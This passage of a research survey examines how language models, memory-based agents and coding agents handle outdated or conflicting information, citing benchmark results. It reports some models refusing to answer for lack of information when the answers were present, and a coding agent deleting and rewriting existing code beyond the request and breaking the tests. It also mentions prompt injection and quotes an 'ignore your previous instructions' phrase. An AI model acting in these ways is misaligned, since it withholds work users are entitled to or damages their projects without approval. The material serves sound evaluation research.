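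One set of questions required three paragraphs in sequence. Given only the first two, the untrained model answered correctly 6% of the time, but its confidence was 71%. Training lowered its confidence to 16%. In a medical case, a newborn's X-ray suggested a blocked bowel but wasn't enough to identify the disease. The model named the right disease in 40% of its answers, and its confidence was 99% before training and 51% after. Adding the biopsy that settled the diagnosis raised the trained model's confidence to 97%, and all ten of its answers were right.

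These tests involved missing evidence and irrelevant paragraphs, not contradictory ones. Training on the old refund page alone, the new page alone, and both together, with and without dates, could extend the method to contradictions. Even then, an old page with no date and no competing page gives the model no sign that it is outdated. At best, the model could learn how often such pages are outdated and lower its confidence accordingly.

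Confidence can also help choose between documents while the model is writing its answer. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first ask the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question, and use the probability of "yes" as one score. The second score measures how strongly the model favours particular next words when it reads only that document. The method adds the two, finds the documents with the highest and lowest totals, and adjusts the model's scores for each possible next word:

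new score = score with all documents + gap × (score with best document − score with worst document)

Here the gap is the difference between the two documents' totals, so the adjustment is larger when one document looks much more useful than the other.

The researchers tested this on DRQA, a set of questions about facts from invented companies. Each question comes with one correct document among others that are outdated, false or irrelevant, and only the dates show which are outdated. With five documents, the method raised accuracy from 11.4% to 16.7% for Qwen3.5-2B, from 17.8% to 21.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 15.0% to 20.3% for Phi-3-medium. Even so, picking one of the five documents at random and copying its answer correctly would give about 20%.

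The low scores make sense because neither confidence measure accounts for the date. An old refund page contains enough information to answer the question, and its figure is as clear as the new page's. The method can reduce an irrelevant document's influence on the answer, but it has no specific way to tell a stale page from a current one. It also produces a single answer, so a user wouldn't learn that the documents conflicted.

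### When a discrepancy is worth mentioning

A system that reports every discrepancy would be tiresome to use. Cattan and colleagues include 161 questions without a conflict and expect a direct answer, with no alternative views or expressions of doubt. They don't count "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" as a conflict, because the dates differ only in precision. Checking every claim against every document is also slow. The method of Liu and colleagues requires 60 comparisons for ten documents and an answer with six claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 took about ten seconds per item in their tests.

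Caution can also leave the user without an answer. For each model, Pham and colleagues reviewed up to 100 questions on which it had missed every correct value. In 92% of Gemma 7B's cases, the response gave no answer and stated that there wasn't enough information, although the passages contained all the values. This behaviour would score well on a test that counted only false statements.

Whether an assistant should mention a conflict depends on whether the evidence settles it and on what the user stands to lose. If the dates show that the 14-day policy replaced the 30-day one, the assistant should answer "14 days", perhaps noting that some older pages still list 30 in case the customer has seen one. If nothing shows which page is current, it should give both periods and suggest checking with the shop before the 14 days run out. Tests of agents should also check what they do, because an agent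 can report a conflict and still act on the wrong value. Some coding agents, covered in a later section, point out the contradiction and then follow the outdated file.

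## Tests of agents with outdated memory and records

An agent that works for the same person over weeks usually has a memory store, where it saves notes or records in one session and retrieves them in later ones. These notes can contradict each other as web pages can, but the agent writes them itself and has to keep them up to date.

### How an old address survives

Suppose a customer, Ana Reyes, has her orders delivered to 12 Mill Lane in York and then moves to 5 Dock Street in Leeds. A typical store handles this change in four steps, and the old address can remain after each one.

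1. **Writing.** After a conversation, a model saves what seems worth keeping as short notes. If Ana mentions her new flat only while asking about curtains, the model may save a note about curtains and leave out the move.
2. **Updating.** The software looks for older notes that the new one affects. In *FadeMem* (2026), for example, it fetches only stored notes that are similar to the new one, and a model then decides whether the two contradict each other. "Ms Reyes has moved to Dock Street" may not be similar enough to "Deliver Ana's parcels to 12 Mill Lane" for the comparison to happen.
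3. **Retrieving.** When Ana places an order, a search for her address may return both notes, or only the old one.
4. **Answering or acting.** The model reads both notes and uses the old address.

When an update fails to remove an old address, a model that later reads both the old and new notes may still choose the newer one. But later steps can't recover the new address if the first step lost it.

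### Changes that nobody announces

People rarely tell an assistant which of its notes are out of date. Ana might complain about the broadband in her Leeds flat without mentioning that she has left York. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict. They built 400 scenarios in which a later statement makes an earlier one wrong without denying it. Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers placed each pair of statements in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens.

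In half of the scenarios, the old and new statements are about the same fact, such as the city where the user lives. In the other half, the new statement is about something the old fact depends on. For example, a user who cycles to work reports a broken leg, so the notes about cycling temporarily stop applying.

Each scenario comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). The second is worded as if it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither statement, such as one for a weekly commuting plan. A language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched human ones 95.8% of the time.

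In the table, the first figure in each cell is for changes to the same fact, and the second is for changes that affect another fact.

| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false assumption | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
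| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, often recognised a change when asked about it directly but acted on it less often. The direct question is easier because it hints that something may have changed. The third question has no such hint, so it is a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of the false assumption in the second. For changes to the same fact, Gemini scored 71.0% on the third question and 30.0% on the second. Much of that gap is probably due to deference to the user, although the two questions also involve different tasks.

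Such deference is more reasonable here than on questions about a shop's policy, because people usually know their own circumstances. If Ana writes "send it to Mill Lane as usual", she may have kept the old flat, and the assistant should ask. Some of the scenarios rest on weak evidence. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the model is expected to infer that the user no longer lives there. A holiday would explain the scorpion equally well. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports that current agents are weakest at asking for clarification when their notes conflict irreconcilably.

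LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems in the test, failed mainly at updating old notes and answering questions. When a new statement arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old note among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of these notes as needing an update. For the second type of question, the later search returned the new information 77.5% of the time, but the model still failed in 99.0% of those cases.

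Chao and colleagues propose a remedy, CUPMEM, that focuses on the update step. It files each note under a type of fact, such as location or health. When new information arrives, a model checks the old notes of that type and of any other type the change might affect. If the user moves, for example, it also checks notes about commuting. The model keeps each note, replaces it, marks it as stale or marks the current value as unknown. When the user asks a question, the assistant treats only active notes as current, and an "unknown" mark stops it from falling back on the old value.

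CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better recognition and better resistance to false assumptions. With CUPMEM, the model recognised 91.0% of changes to the same fact but acted on only 32.0% of them, so correcting the memory store is not enough to correct what the assistant does. CUPMEM and the benchmark have the same designers, so an independent test would be useful. However, the designers fixed CUPMEM's categories before the evaluation and built them separately from the topics used to generate the scenarios.

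### Separating retrieval errors from reading errors

An agent may answer wrongly because its search missed the current note, or because the model read that note but chose a different one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures these two errors separately. It contains 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's team, and the final tests cover 468 of them. All versions of a fact are added to the memory store as sentences, in chronological order, and the agent must then give the current value.

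An ordinary similarity search ranked an old version first for 53.0% of the questions. Putting the newer of the two best matches first reduced this to 4.9%, but the answers did not improve accordingly. Qwen2.5-14B read the top five results without dates, and its accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9% after the sorting. GLM-4.6's rose only from 61.1% to 67.7%. The order of the results seems to explain much of Qwen's drop. When Murshed reversed the order, sorting by date improved Qwen's accuracy by 13.9 points instead of reducing it by 22.9.

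A second comparison isolates the reading error. For every question, both stores returned the same sentence first, but one had kept the old versions and returned them lower in the results, while the other had overwritten them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Store | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
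| Keeps old versions | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Overwrites old versions | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The top result was identical in both stores, so the gap without dates must come from the sentences ranked below it. A developer who checked only whether the top result was current would have rated the two stores equally. Showing the year of each fact almost closed the gap, so it is a simple fix for any store that has reliable dates.

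Version numbers were less effective in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told two models that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones, then asked 74 questions, each with four numbered statements. Both models answered every question correctly when given the current statement and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 wrong answers, the models gave the obsolete value.

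The obsolete values in this test were often well-known facts that the models may have learned in training, while the updates were fictional. A customer's old address wouldn't have that advantage over a new one. For example, the store first listed Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later listed Thomas Kyd. In Murshed's tests, by contrast, the two models could answer only 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions without any notes, and they handled dated versions well. The models and the markers also differed between the two studies, so this comparison can't show whether prior knowledge explains the different results. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest repeating their test with unfamiliar names.

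Retrieving more notes can lower accuracy. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the current statement was present every time.

### The price of overwriting

Overwriting an old note removes the reading error, but the store must first match notes that describe the same fact. Murshed measured the effect of matching mistakes by shortening names, so that later sentences might mention only "Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard". The table shows how often the search ranked the current version first.

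| How the store matches notes | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the sentences | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Approximate spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of known short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Approximate spelling, for notes and questions | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Perfect matching of notes | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Exact matching works very well when customers appear under their full names, but it almost stops working when a name is shortened. Even perfect matching loses accuracy, because the search still has to connect the full name in the question with the short name in the note. Applying the same name matching to questions reduces that loss without additional data. However, these short names follow simple rules, and every question contains the full name. With real nicknames and misspellings, matching against a list of known forms scored two to three points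 higher than matching by approximate spelling.

Murshed also tested three existing memory products and one published method on 150 facts, and each had a different weakness. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use these marks. Using them raised the accuracy of the final answers from 59.3% to 89.3%. A newer release of Mem0 no longer compared new notes with old ones, as an earlier release had. When run on GLM-4.6, LangMem combined several versions of a fact into one chronological note, so the answering model often received both the old and new values.

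ERASE, the published method, uses a model to check whether stored facts close to a new one are still true, and then keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6, 98.0% of the final answers were correct, compared with 86.7% with Qwen2.5-14B, partly because Qwen also deleted facts about people the new sentence did not mention. For 13.3% of the facts, no version remained in the search results. The sample was small and the tests covered only particular releases, so the results are better evidence of how such systems can fail than of which one to choose.

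### Which cues make a model follow an old note

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on 300 scenarios. The model had to choose one of three actions, such as which meeting room to book. In half of the scenarios it had only the stored note to go on. In the other half, the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar with the meeting in Room B when the old note gave Room A. The researchers kept two measures apart:

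reliance = share of actions that use the old value

effect of the note = accuracy with the note − accuracy without it

When the old note was the only evidence, models relied on it 92% to 100% of the time. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the note was out of date, so this result mainly shows that models use their notes, though Hu and Ramachandran call it over-trust. Turning on reasoning mode did not help in these scenarios, which is unsurprising because there was no conflicting evidence to reason about.

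The scenarios with a calendar are more informative. The first two columns of figures show how often each model followed the old note instead of the authoritative value. The note was plain in the first column and carried the strongest misleading cues, including a newer date, in the second. The other three columns show accuracy in a separate test of remedies.

| Model | Followed plain note | Followed misleading note | Accuracy, both values unmarked | Accuracy, sources and dates shown | Accuracy, old note removed |
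|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19% | 63% | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 72% | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 93% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 41% | 95% | 100% |

The largest model ignored every plain note but followed every misleading one, which cut its accuracy from 100% to zero. The researchers varied four cues independently to find out which ones mattered. A newer date increased reliance on the note by 52 and 56 points in the two larger models and by 26 and 15 points in the two smaller ones. A one-day difference was enough to increase reliance. Removing the label identifying the text as notes added 23 to 39 points, and an official-sounding source added 11 to 14. Placing the old note first increased reliance in the smallest model but reduced it in the two largest.

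The larger models' response to dates is partly reasonable, since a genuine note from Tuesday can be better evidence than a calendar entry from Monday, and these models also read dates more accurately. The error came from the date itself, which the researchers had falsified. Dates in a real store can also mislead, as the collection dates did in an earlier experiment. For example, if the agent imports an old email today, Ana's York address may get today's date.

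The models also followed the same wrong statement when the researchers presented it as a document instead of a stored note. The three smaller models followed the document more often than the note, and the largest followed both about equally often. All four Qwen models are small, and the calendar was text in the prompt, not a tool that the agent could consult again. Of three Llama models tested for comparison, the two larger ones also showed the stronger effect of a newer date.

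### Training, repairing or selecting by rule

Researchers disagree about the remedy partly because they see the fault in different steps. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) blames the way agents maintain their notes and proposes training them to do it better. On 78 questions about facts that changed during real conversations, GPT-5.4 was 92% accurate when it could read the full conversation and 77% accurate when it could keep only 300 characters of notes, which it rewrote after each session.

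Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B on artificial conversations, rewarding it for giving the current value. Its accuracy on the 78 real questions rose from 9.0% to 16.7% (from 7 correct answers to 13), a small gain from a single training run. The diagnosis is also uncertain, because every question concerned a fact that had changed. Some of the errors came from notes that no longer contained the fact at all, so short notes might lose stable facts equally often. Increasing the allowance from 300 to about 7,150 characters did not help in longer conversations, however. With about 48 sessions, accuracy was 28% at both sizes, though Patel tested this on only 25 questions.

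A second approach checks the response before the user sees it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, point out that a draft can depend on an old fact without stating it. For example, an assistant might recommend a collection point near Mill Lane without mentioning Ana's address. By checking each claim in a draft, GPT-5.5 found 88% to 100% of outdated assumptions in answers to direct questions and questions with false assumptions, but only 38% in answers to open requests. Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also lists what has changed in the user's life, checks the draft against each change, and rewrites the draft if necessary.

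On STALE, StateAuditor scored 73.6%, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version that did not verify changes in this way. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the new method. StateAuditor costs about $0.34 for the three questions in a scenario and adds about five seconds to a response. It also rewrote about 80% of drafts when there was no conflict, mostly to add a question for the user. A version that made only corrections rewrote 3% of those drafts and still scored 72.3%. StateAuditor did not improve results on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

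The third approach lets ordinary code choose the current value. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, first published their work under the title *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. A model reads the retrieved notes and lists every value that answers the question, along with its version number. The code then applies one rule:

answer = the listed value with the highest version number

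They tested this on numbered statements from the same benchmark that Poikarayil and colleagues used, with 100 questions at each of four history lengths. GPT-4o-mini answered 67.2% correctly in one step. Listing the values before the model chose one raised accuracy to 76.0%, and having code choose instead raised it to 78.0%. Most of the gain came from the two-step procedure, although a less random setting for the model's output may have contributed. Using code to choose added only two points overall and none with the longest history. The original title claimed more than these results support, since the model usually chose the newest value correctly once it had a clean list.

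Code always makes the same choice from the same list, and a company can inspect and test the rule. For a delivery address, these advantages may matter more than two percentage points of average accuracy.

### What selection by rule requires

The rule works only if the notes share an identifier for the customer and the type of fact, their order is reliable, only one value can be valid at a time, and the question is about the present. On 45 questions about real conversations, the two-step method with code got 26 right, while answering directly got 29 right. The two-step method's failures included a question about the previous value, which the rule had discarded, and one that required combining information over a period.

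Changes that the user only implies are harder to handle. When Ana complains about her broadband in Leeds, no new address enters the store, so the code will always select Mill Lane, which still has the highest number. The newest note would also be the wrong choice for some orders if Ana announced a move for next month, gave a temporary address for one parcel, or had separate addresses for home and work.

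A model can propose the implied change, but code can't confirm it by checking dates alone. Sun and He's StateAuditor must support each proposed change with two quotations, and code checks that both are genuine and that the second is newer. The check rejected all 900 examples with invented evidence, reversed dates or similar faults. It also accepted all 290 examples in which the newer statement was genuine but did not replace the older one. A note that Ana's sister has moved to Leeds could pass the same check.

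Sometimes nothing shows which value is newer. *MoM* (2026) gave memory stores two conflicting reports of an object's location, then a check that showed which was right. A store that overwrites old values gave one confident answer, which was right only by chance. A system that recorded both reports as disputed flagged the conflict every time before the check and answered 97.9% of questions correctly after it. A store that kept all the text flagged the conflict 96.4% of the time but answered 57.1% of questions correctly after the check.

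These approaches can be combined. *LatticeMind* (2026) stores notes under fixed identifiers, selects the value with stronger evidence, breaks ties by recency, and uses a model only as a last resort. For Ana's address, it would be sensible to have a model detect the hint about Leeds, the assistant ask her for the new address, and code store her reply with the date it takes effect.

### From answers to records

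None of the main tests above has an agent write a business record from an outdated value. Chao and colleagues grade written advice, and most of the others grade short answers. Hu and Ramachandran come closest, but their models only choose an action from the options in a fixed prompt, and no booking takes place. A company therefore can't use these error rates to estimate how many of its orders would go to an old address.

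The rate for records could be lower. Ordering software often copies the address directly from the customer database and may reject an entry that doesn't match. An agent with tools could also look up the address again before placing the order. But a person who reads "your parcel will go to Mill Lane" can object, whereas a wrong address in a database may go unnoticed until the parcel is lost.

A wrong record could also create new evidence for the old value. If the agent writes Mill Lane into an order today, the store will contain the old address with a newer date than Ana's notice of her move. A rule that selects the latest entry would then choose Mill Lane, and the results on dates suggest that larger models might do the same. This is an inference from separate experiments, not a measured effect.

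A direct test would give an agent a working customer database with the new address and a stored note with the old one, ask it to create an order, and inspect the resulting entry. If the agent uses the old address, later sessions could show whether it repeats its own mistake. The test should also check that old orders keep their original address. If Ana asks where her March parcel went, for example, the agent should answer Mill Lane. Murshed warns against overwriting where the history is itself the record, as in an audit.

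## Experiments with coding agents and outdated guidance

A coding agent is a language model that opens and edits the files of a software project and runs commands. The memory tests in the previous section mostly graded short answers or written advice. A coding agent produces a changed program that researchers can run, so they can trace outdated information from the model's input to its effects on the program.

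A coding agent's outdated information can come from its training or its context. The model may have learned an old version of a software library in training while the documentation in its context is current, in which case it should trust the documentation. But a project's written guidance may also be out of date while its code is current, and then the agent should distrust the guidance.

### Current documentation against outdated knowledge

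Programmers call functions from libraries, and the developers of those libraries sometimes rename a function, remove it or change its parameters (the values a programmer passes to it). Old calls then fail or behave differently. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the new form when they have the documentation for it. They collected 270 changes released after December 2023 in popular Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas. In 45 cases, the developers had withdrawn a function or planned to, and recommended a replacement. Another 128 functions had changed, and 97 were new.

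The 11 models, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of CodeLlama, had finished training before these releases. Each one wrote a short example of the updated function, either from a brief description of the change or from the description and the full documentation. The researchers used two measures:

adoption rate = examples that use at least part of the update ÷ all examples

executable rate = examples that run without an error ÷ examples that use at least part of the update

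With the description alone, the average adoption rate was 74.64% and the executable rate was 42.55%. Adding the documentation raised them to 92.87% and 66.36%. The executable rate overstates the models' success because it leaves out the examples that ignored the update. Across all examples, about 34% used the update and ran with the description alone, and about 58% did with the documentation. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised that share to 67%.

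Although about a third of the examples failed, far fewer kept the old call. With the reasoning and the final check, 195 of 2,970 examples ignored the update. Of these, 16.4% used only the old call and 12.3% mixed old and new calls, together about 2% of all examples. The conflict is clearest for the 45 withdrawn functions, where an old call competes with a documented replacement. Models failed to adopt the replacement in only 3 of the 495 examples for these functions. Ashik and colleagues stress that outdated patterns persist, but in their results models seldom kept an old call once they had the documentation and a reminder to check for it.

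The 2% could be too low. Another 82 examples ignored the documentation in other ways, and some of these also used an older function. For instance, GPT-4o mini called NumPy's older `unique` when the documentation covered the new `unique_values`. About 200 examples used the updated function with the wrong parameters, some of which may have been the old parameters. Without the reasoning and the check, about 7% of examples ignored the update, and the researchers did not sort these by cause. They also used another model to judge whether each example adopted the update. Its labels differed from human annotators' labels on 8.6% of a sample, so rates this small are uncertain.

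The task was also easier than ordinary programming in one way, because the prompt named the function to demonstrate. Programmers usually describe a goal instead, and the model has to infer that the documentation affects how to reach it.

Old names influenced agents much more in a test by Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They replaced some of the names in Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, with invented ones. With five names replaced, agents used the new name correctly in 30% of cases. With ten replaced, this fell to 18%, and in 35% of cases the agents used both old and new names. For four invented libraries, by contrast, models given the exact rules and source files met at least 9 of the 12 requirements in 299 of 300 trials. None of the 154 trials without this material produced a complete solution. The tasks differed, so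 the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier finding that models are less likely to follow a document when they have thoroughly learned something that conflicts with it.

### When the older call is the right one

Many projects stay on an old version of a library because upgrading would break other parts of the program. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems that each name the library version the code must run on. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen both older and newer ways to write the same code in training. They had to choose the one that worked with the stated version, which wasn't always the newest.

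The best commercial models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved roughly half of the problems. With three retrieved documents, GPT-4.1 improved from 48.5% to 58.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest at 59.4%. The search found only about half of the relevant documents, so the remaining failures can't all be explained by models ignoring documentation.

Error messages helped GPT-4.1 more than documents did. When it was shown the error from a simple test after a failed attempt and allowed to try again, it solved 63.4% of the problems. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini went from 44.2% to 68.0%. The final grading used similar tests, so an agent that had to write its own tests would probably gain less. Still, a call that doesn't exist in the installed version usually causes an error, which the model can act on without knowing which version is newer.

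### Versions that models choose themselves

A model writing a new program may also have to choose which version of a library to use. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow to ten recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to write the code and state the version of each library, either in a comment next to the import or in a separate list. They had no documentation, so their choices reflect parametric knowledge and whatever the question suggested.

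The models tended to choose popular releases from 9 to 31 months before the end of their training data. That data could have included newer releases, so the training cutoff alone doesn't explain the choice. One possible reason is that older versions appear more often in training text.

When the models stated versions in comments, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks included at least one version with a publicly known security vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended. Version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library, for example, has seven known vulnerabilities but installs without an error, so a developer gets no warning.

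The models' choices account for only part of this exposure. In the separate list, GPT-5.4 gave a version for 6.45% of library uses, and the researchers filled the gaps with the latest release. Still, 28.1% of its tasks included a vulnerable version, compared with 46.2% when it stated most versions itself. The 18-point difference is a better guide to the effect of choosing old versions, although the model's code also differed between the two tests. The researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, which raises both figures. Three quarters of the questions dated from 2020 to 2022, which may have encouraged the models to choose older versions.

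Telling the models to choose safe versions did not meaningfully help, but giving them version limits from an outside source reduced the exposure substantially. This is expected, since a model's training data can't include vulnerabilities that became known after training, while a program can look them up.

### Written rules against working code

Project documentation can be the outdated source. Developers often keep an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of every session. It may list the commands for running tests, describe the folders and set conventions for new code. If the team changes the code without updating the file, the agent receives instructions that contradict the code.

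Mohammadi and colleagues built a project with ten written rules in a file called STYLE.md and existing code that contradicted either four or all ten of them. One rule covered whether to store money as whole cents or as floating-point numbers, which can introduce small rounding errors. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the written rules wherever the code contradicted them, even when the researchers made the rules require the worse practice and the code use the better one.

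A further comparison included projects without any written rules. The table shows how often agents wrote the better form, over ten trials per condition.

| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| Code that showed the better form, no rules | 1,065 | 33% |
| Rules that demanded the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that an outdated standard is worse than none. That holds for these rules, though some of them, such as how to capitalise names, are matters of taste. In the middle row, where no rule competed with the existing code, the code still led to the better form only a third of the time, so it seems to be a weak guide to conventions even when it is the only one.

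Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, ran a larger experiment with 40 small Python projects. Each had working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To add the feature, an agent had to make four or five choices on which the file and the code disagreed. For example, the file called for progress messages with `print`, while every existing module used the `logging` library. They covered 16 kinds of choice and used each in both directions, so that a general preference for one convention wouldn't favour either source.

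The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice unmodified and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects, for a total of 320 runs. The sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagreed, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

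| Measure | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file, no sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, no sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named the conflict, no sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, no sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the file. Claude Code nearly always told the user about the conflict, but then wrote the new code as the file prescribed. In one reply, it described the existing modules as violating CLAUDE.md. A warning in the final reply therefore doesn't mean that an agent has acted on it. Because the user learned of the problem, these runs don't fully match the confident errors described earlier.

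Codex CLI followed the file without comment in 60 of its 80 runs. In the other 20, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of these 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a list of named constants with plain text values, as the file prescribed, and the tests could no longer find the list.

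Adding the sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4% overall. Neither agent rewrote existing code, all tests passed, and both agents reported conflicts in every run. Codex CLI went from reporting conflicts in 2 runs to reporting them in all 80, which matches the earlier finding that models can describe many conflicts they don't mention unless asked.

### Instructions and tool output

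Xu and Wu attribute these results to how an agent receives each source. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a message before the user's request, with a note that the model must follow the file exactly. Codex CLI uses a similar message without that note. The code arrives later as tool output, the text returned when the agent opens a file or runs a command.

Developers train models to rank these inputs, treating messages from the developer and the user as instructions and tool output as information. OpenAI's published rules for its models give tool output no authority of its own. This protects users against prompt injection, in which someone hides a command such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that the agent will read. According to Xu and Wu, the same ranking leads a model to follow an old line in the instruction file over the code that line used to describe.

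The experiment supports part of this account. The project file's wording and position were the same in both conditions, but adding one instruction about precedence reversed most of the agents' choices. The agents had therefore read the code and could follow its conventions, but they needed to be told that they could.

The experiment doesn't show that the convention file prevailed because of its position, since the researchers never moved the same rules into tool output or put the code into the user's message. Several other explanations would fit the result. A line such as "Use `print` for progress messages" is a direct instruction, while existing code only shows what other programmers have done, and an agent may give more weight to an explicit rule wherever it finds one. It may also reason, as many human programmers would, that a convention file exists to specify how new code should look,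 so old modules that break a rule don't show that the rule is wrong.

The results of Mohammadi and colleagues count somewhat against an explanation based on position alone. Their STYLE.md was an ordinary project file, which agents would normally open with a tool, yet agents followed it in every conflict. However, the tasks seem to have told agents to reread the file, which could have given it the authority of an instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of authority, the form of the text and the order of reading.

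A simple ranking doesn't predict all of the results. For choices about money or configuration, Claude Code followed the instruction file less than half of the time, although it received the file in the same way as for every other choice. Perhaps the model gave more weight to consistency where a mismatch could cause wrong results.

A direct test would present the same rule either as an instruction or as tool output, and word it either as a command ("use `print`") or as a description ("this project uses `print`"), giving four versions. If position mattered most, the agent would follow the rule much less often when it appeared as tool output, however it was worded. If wording mattered most, the agent would follow the command in both places. The added sentence also needs a control, because it both set an order of precedence and asked the agent to report conflicts. A version that only asked for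 the report would show whether looking for conflicts is enough to change the code.

### When the file is newer than the code

In Xu and Wu's experiment, the file was always the outdated source, but the code can be outdated instead when a team writes a rule before changing its code. Suppose a company finds rounding errors in its invoices and adds "Store amounts of money as whole cents" to its instruction file, while its existing modules still use floating-point numbers. An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions would probably follow the existing code and write another module with the same rounding error.

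Nobody has tested the sentence on files that contain new policies, but the published results allow an estimate. Xu and Wu don't describe any dates or project history that would have shown an agent which convention came first. If the same 40 files had contained new policies, the agents would have read the same text and probably made the same choices, but different choices would have been marked right. In that case, 90.1% of choices would have been right without the sentence and at most 8.6% with it, since 91.4% followed the code.

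Mohammadi and colleagues included projects whose written rules were better than the code, though without any such sentence. The agents followed the rules there too, as a team introducing a new policy would want.

Whether the sentence helps therefore depends on how often the file is the outdated source. If *s* is the share of conflicts in which it is, then:

right choices without the sentence = 4.2% × *s* + 90.1% × (1 − *s*)

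right choices with the sentence = 91.4% × *s* + 8.6% × (1 − *s*)

| Conflicts in which the file is outdated | Right without the sentence | Right with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69% | 29% |
| 50% | 47% | 50% |
| 75% | 26% | 71% |
| 90% | 13% | 83% |

The two approaches work equally well when the file is outdated in about 48% of conflicts. The sentence would help a user who works on neglected projects a great deal, but a team that is changing its conventions would be better off without it. Xu and Wu also suggest that the makers of coding agents build the rule into their products. That would be riskier, because the rule would apply to both kinds of project, and a team might not know why the agent disregards its new policy.

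Asking the agent to report inconsistencies is useful in either case. If it follows the old floating-point code but mentions that the file specifies whole cents, a reviewer can still correct the code. This depends on someone reading the reply, which is less certain when the agent works unattended.

A more selective rule could use the project's version history, which records when each line last changed. If the code moved to `logging` after someone wrote the line about `print`, the line is probably stale. If the line about whole cents is newer than the modules that break it, it is probably a new policy. As described earlier, these dates can mislead, because reformatting a file makes every line look new. Teams can avoid much of the ambiguity by writing the reason into the rule, such as "From 1 October, new code stores money as whole cents; older modules still use floating-point numbers." It remains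 to be tested whether current agents would follow such a line over a general instruction to follow the code.

### Outdated commands and folders

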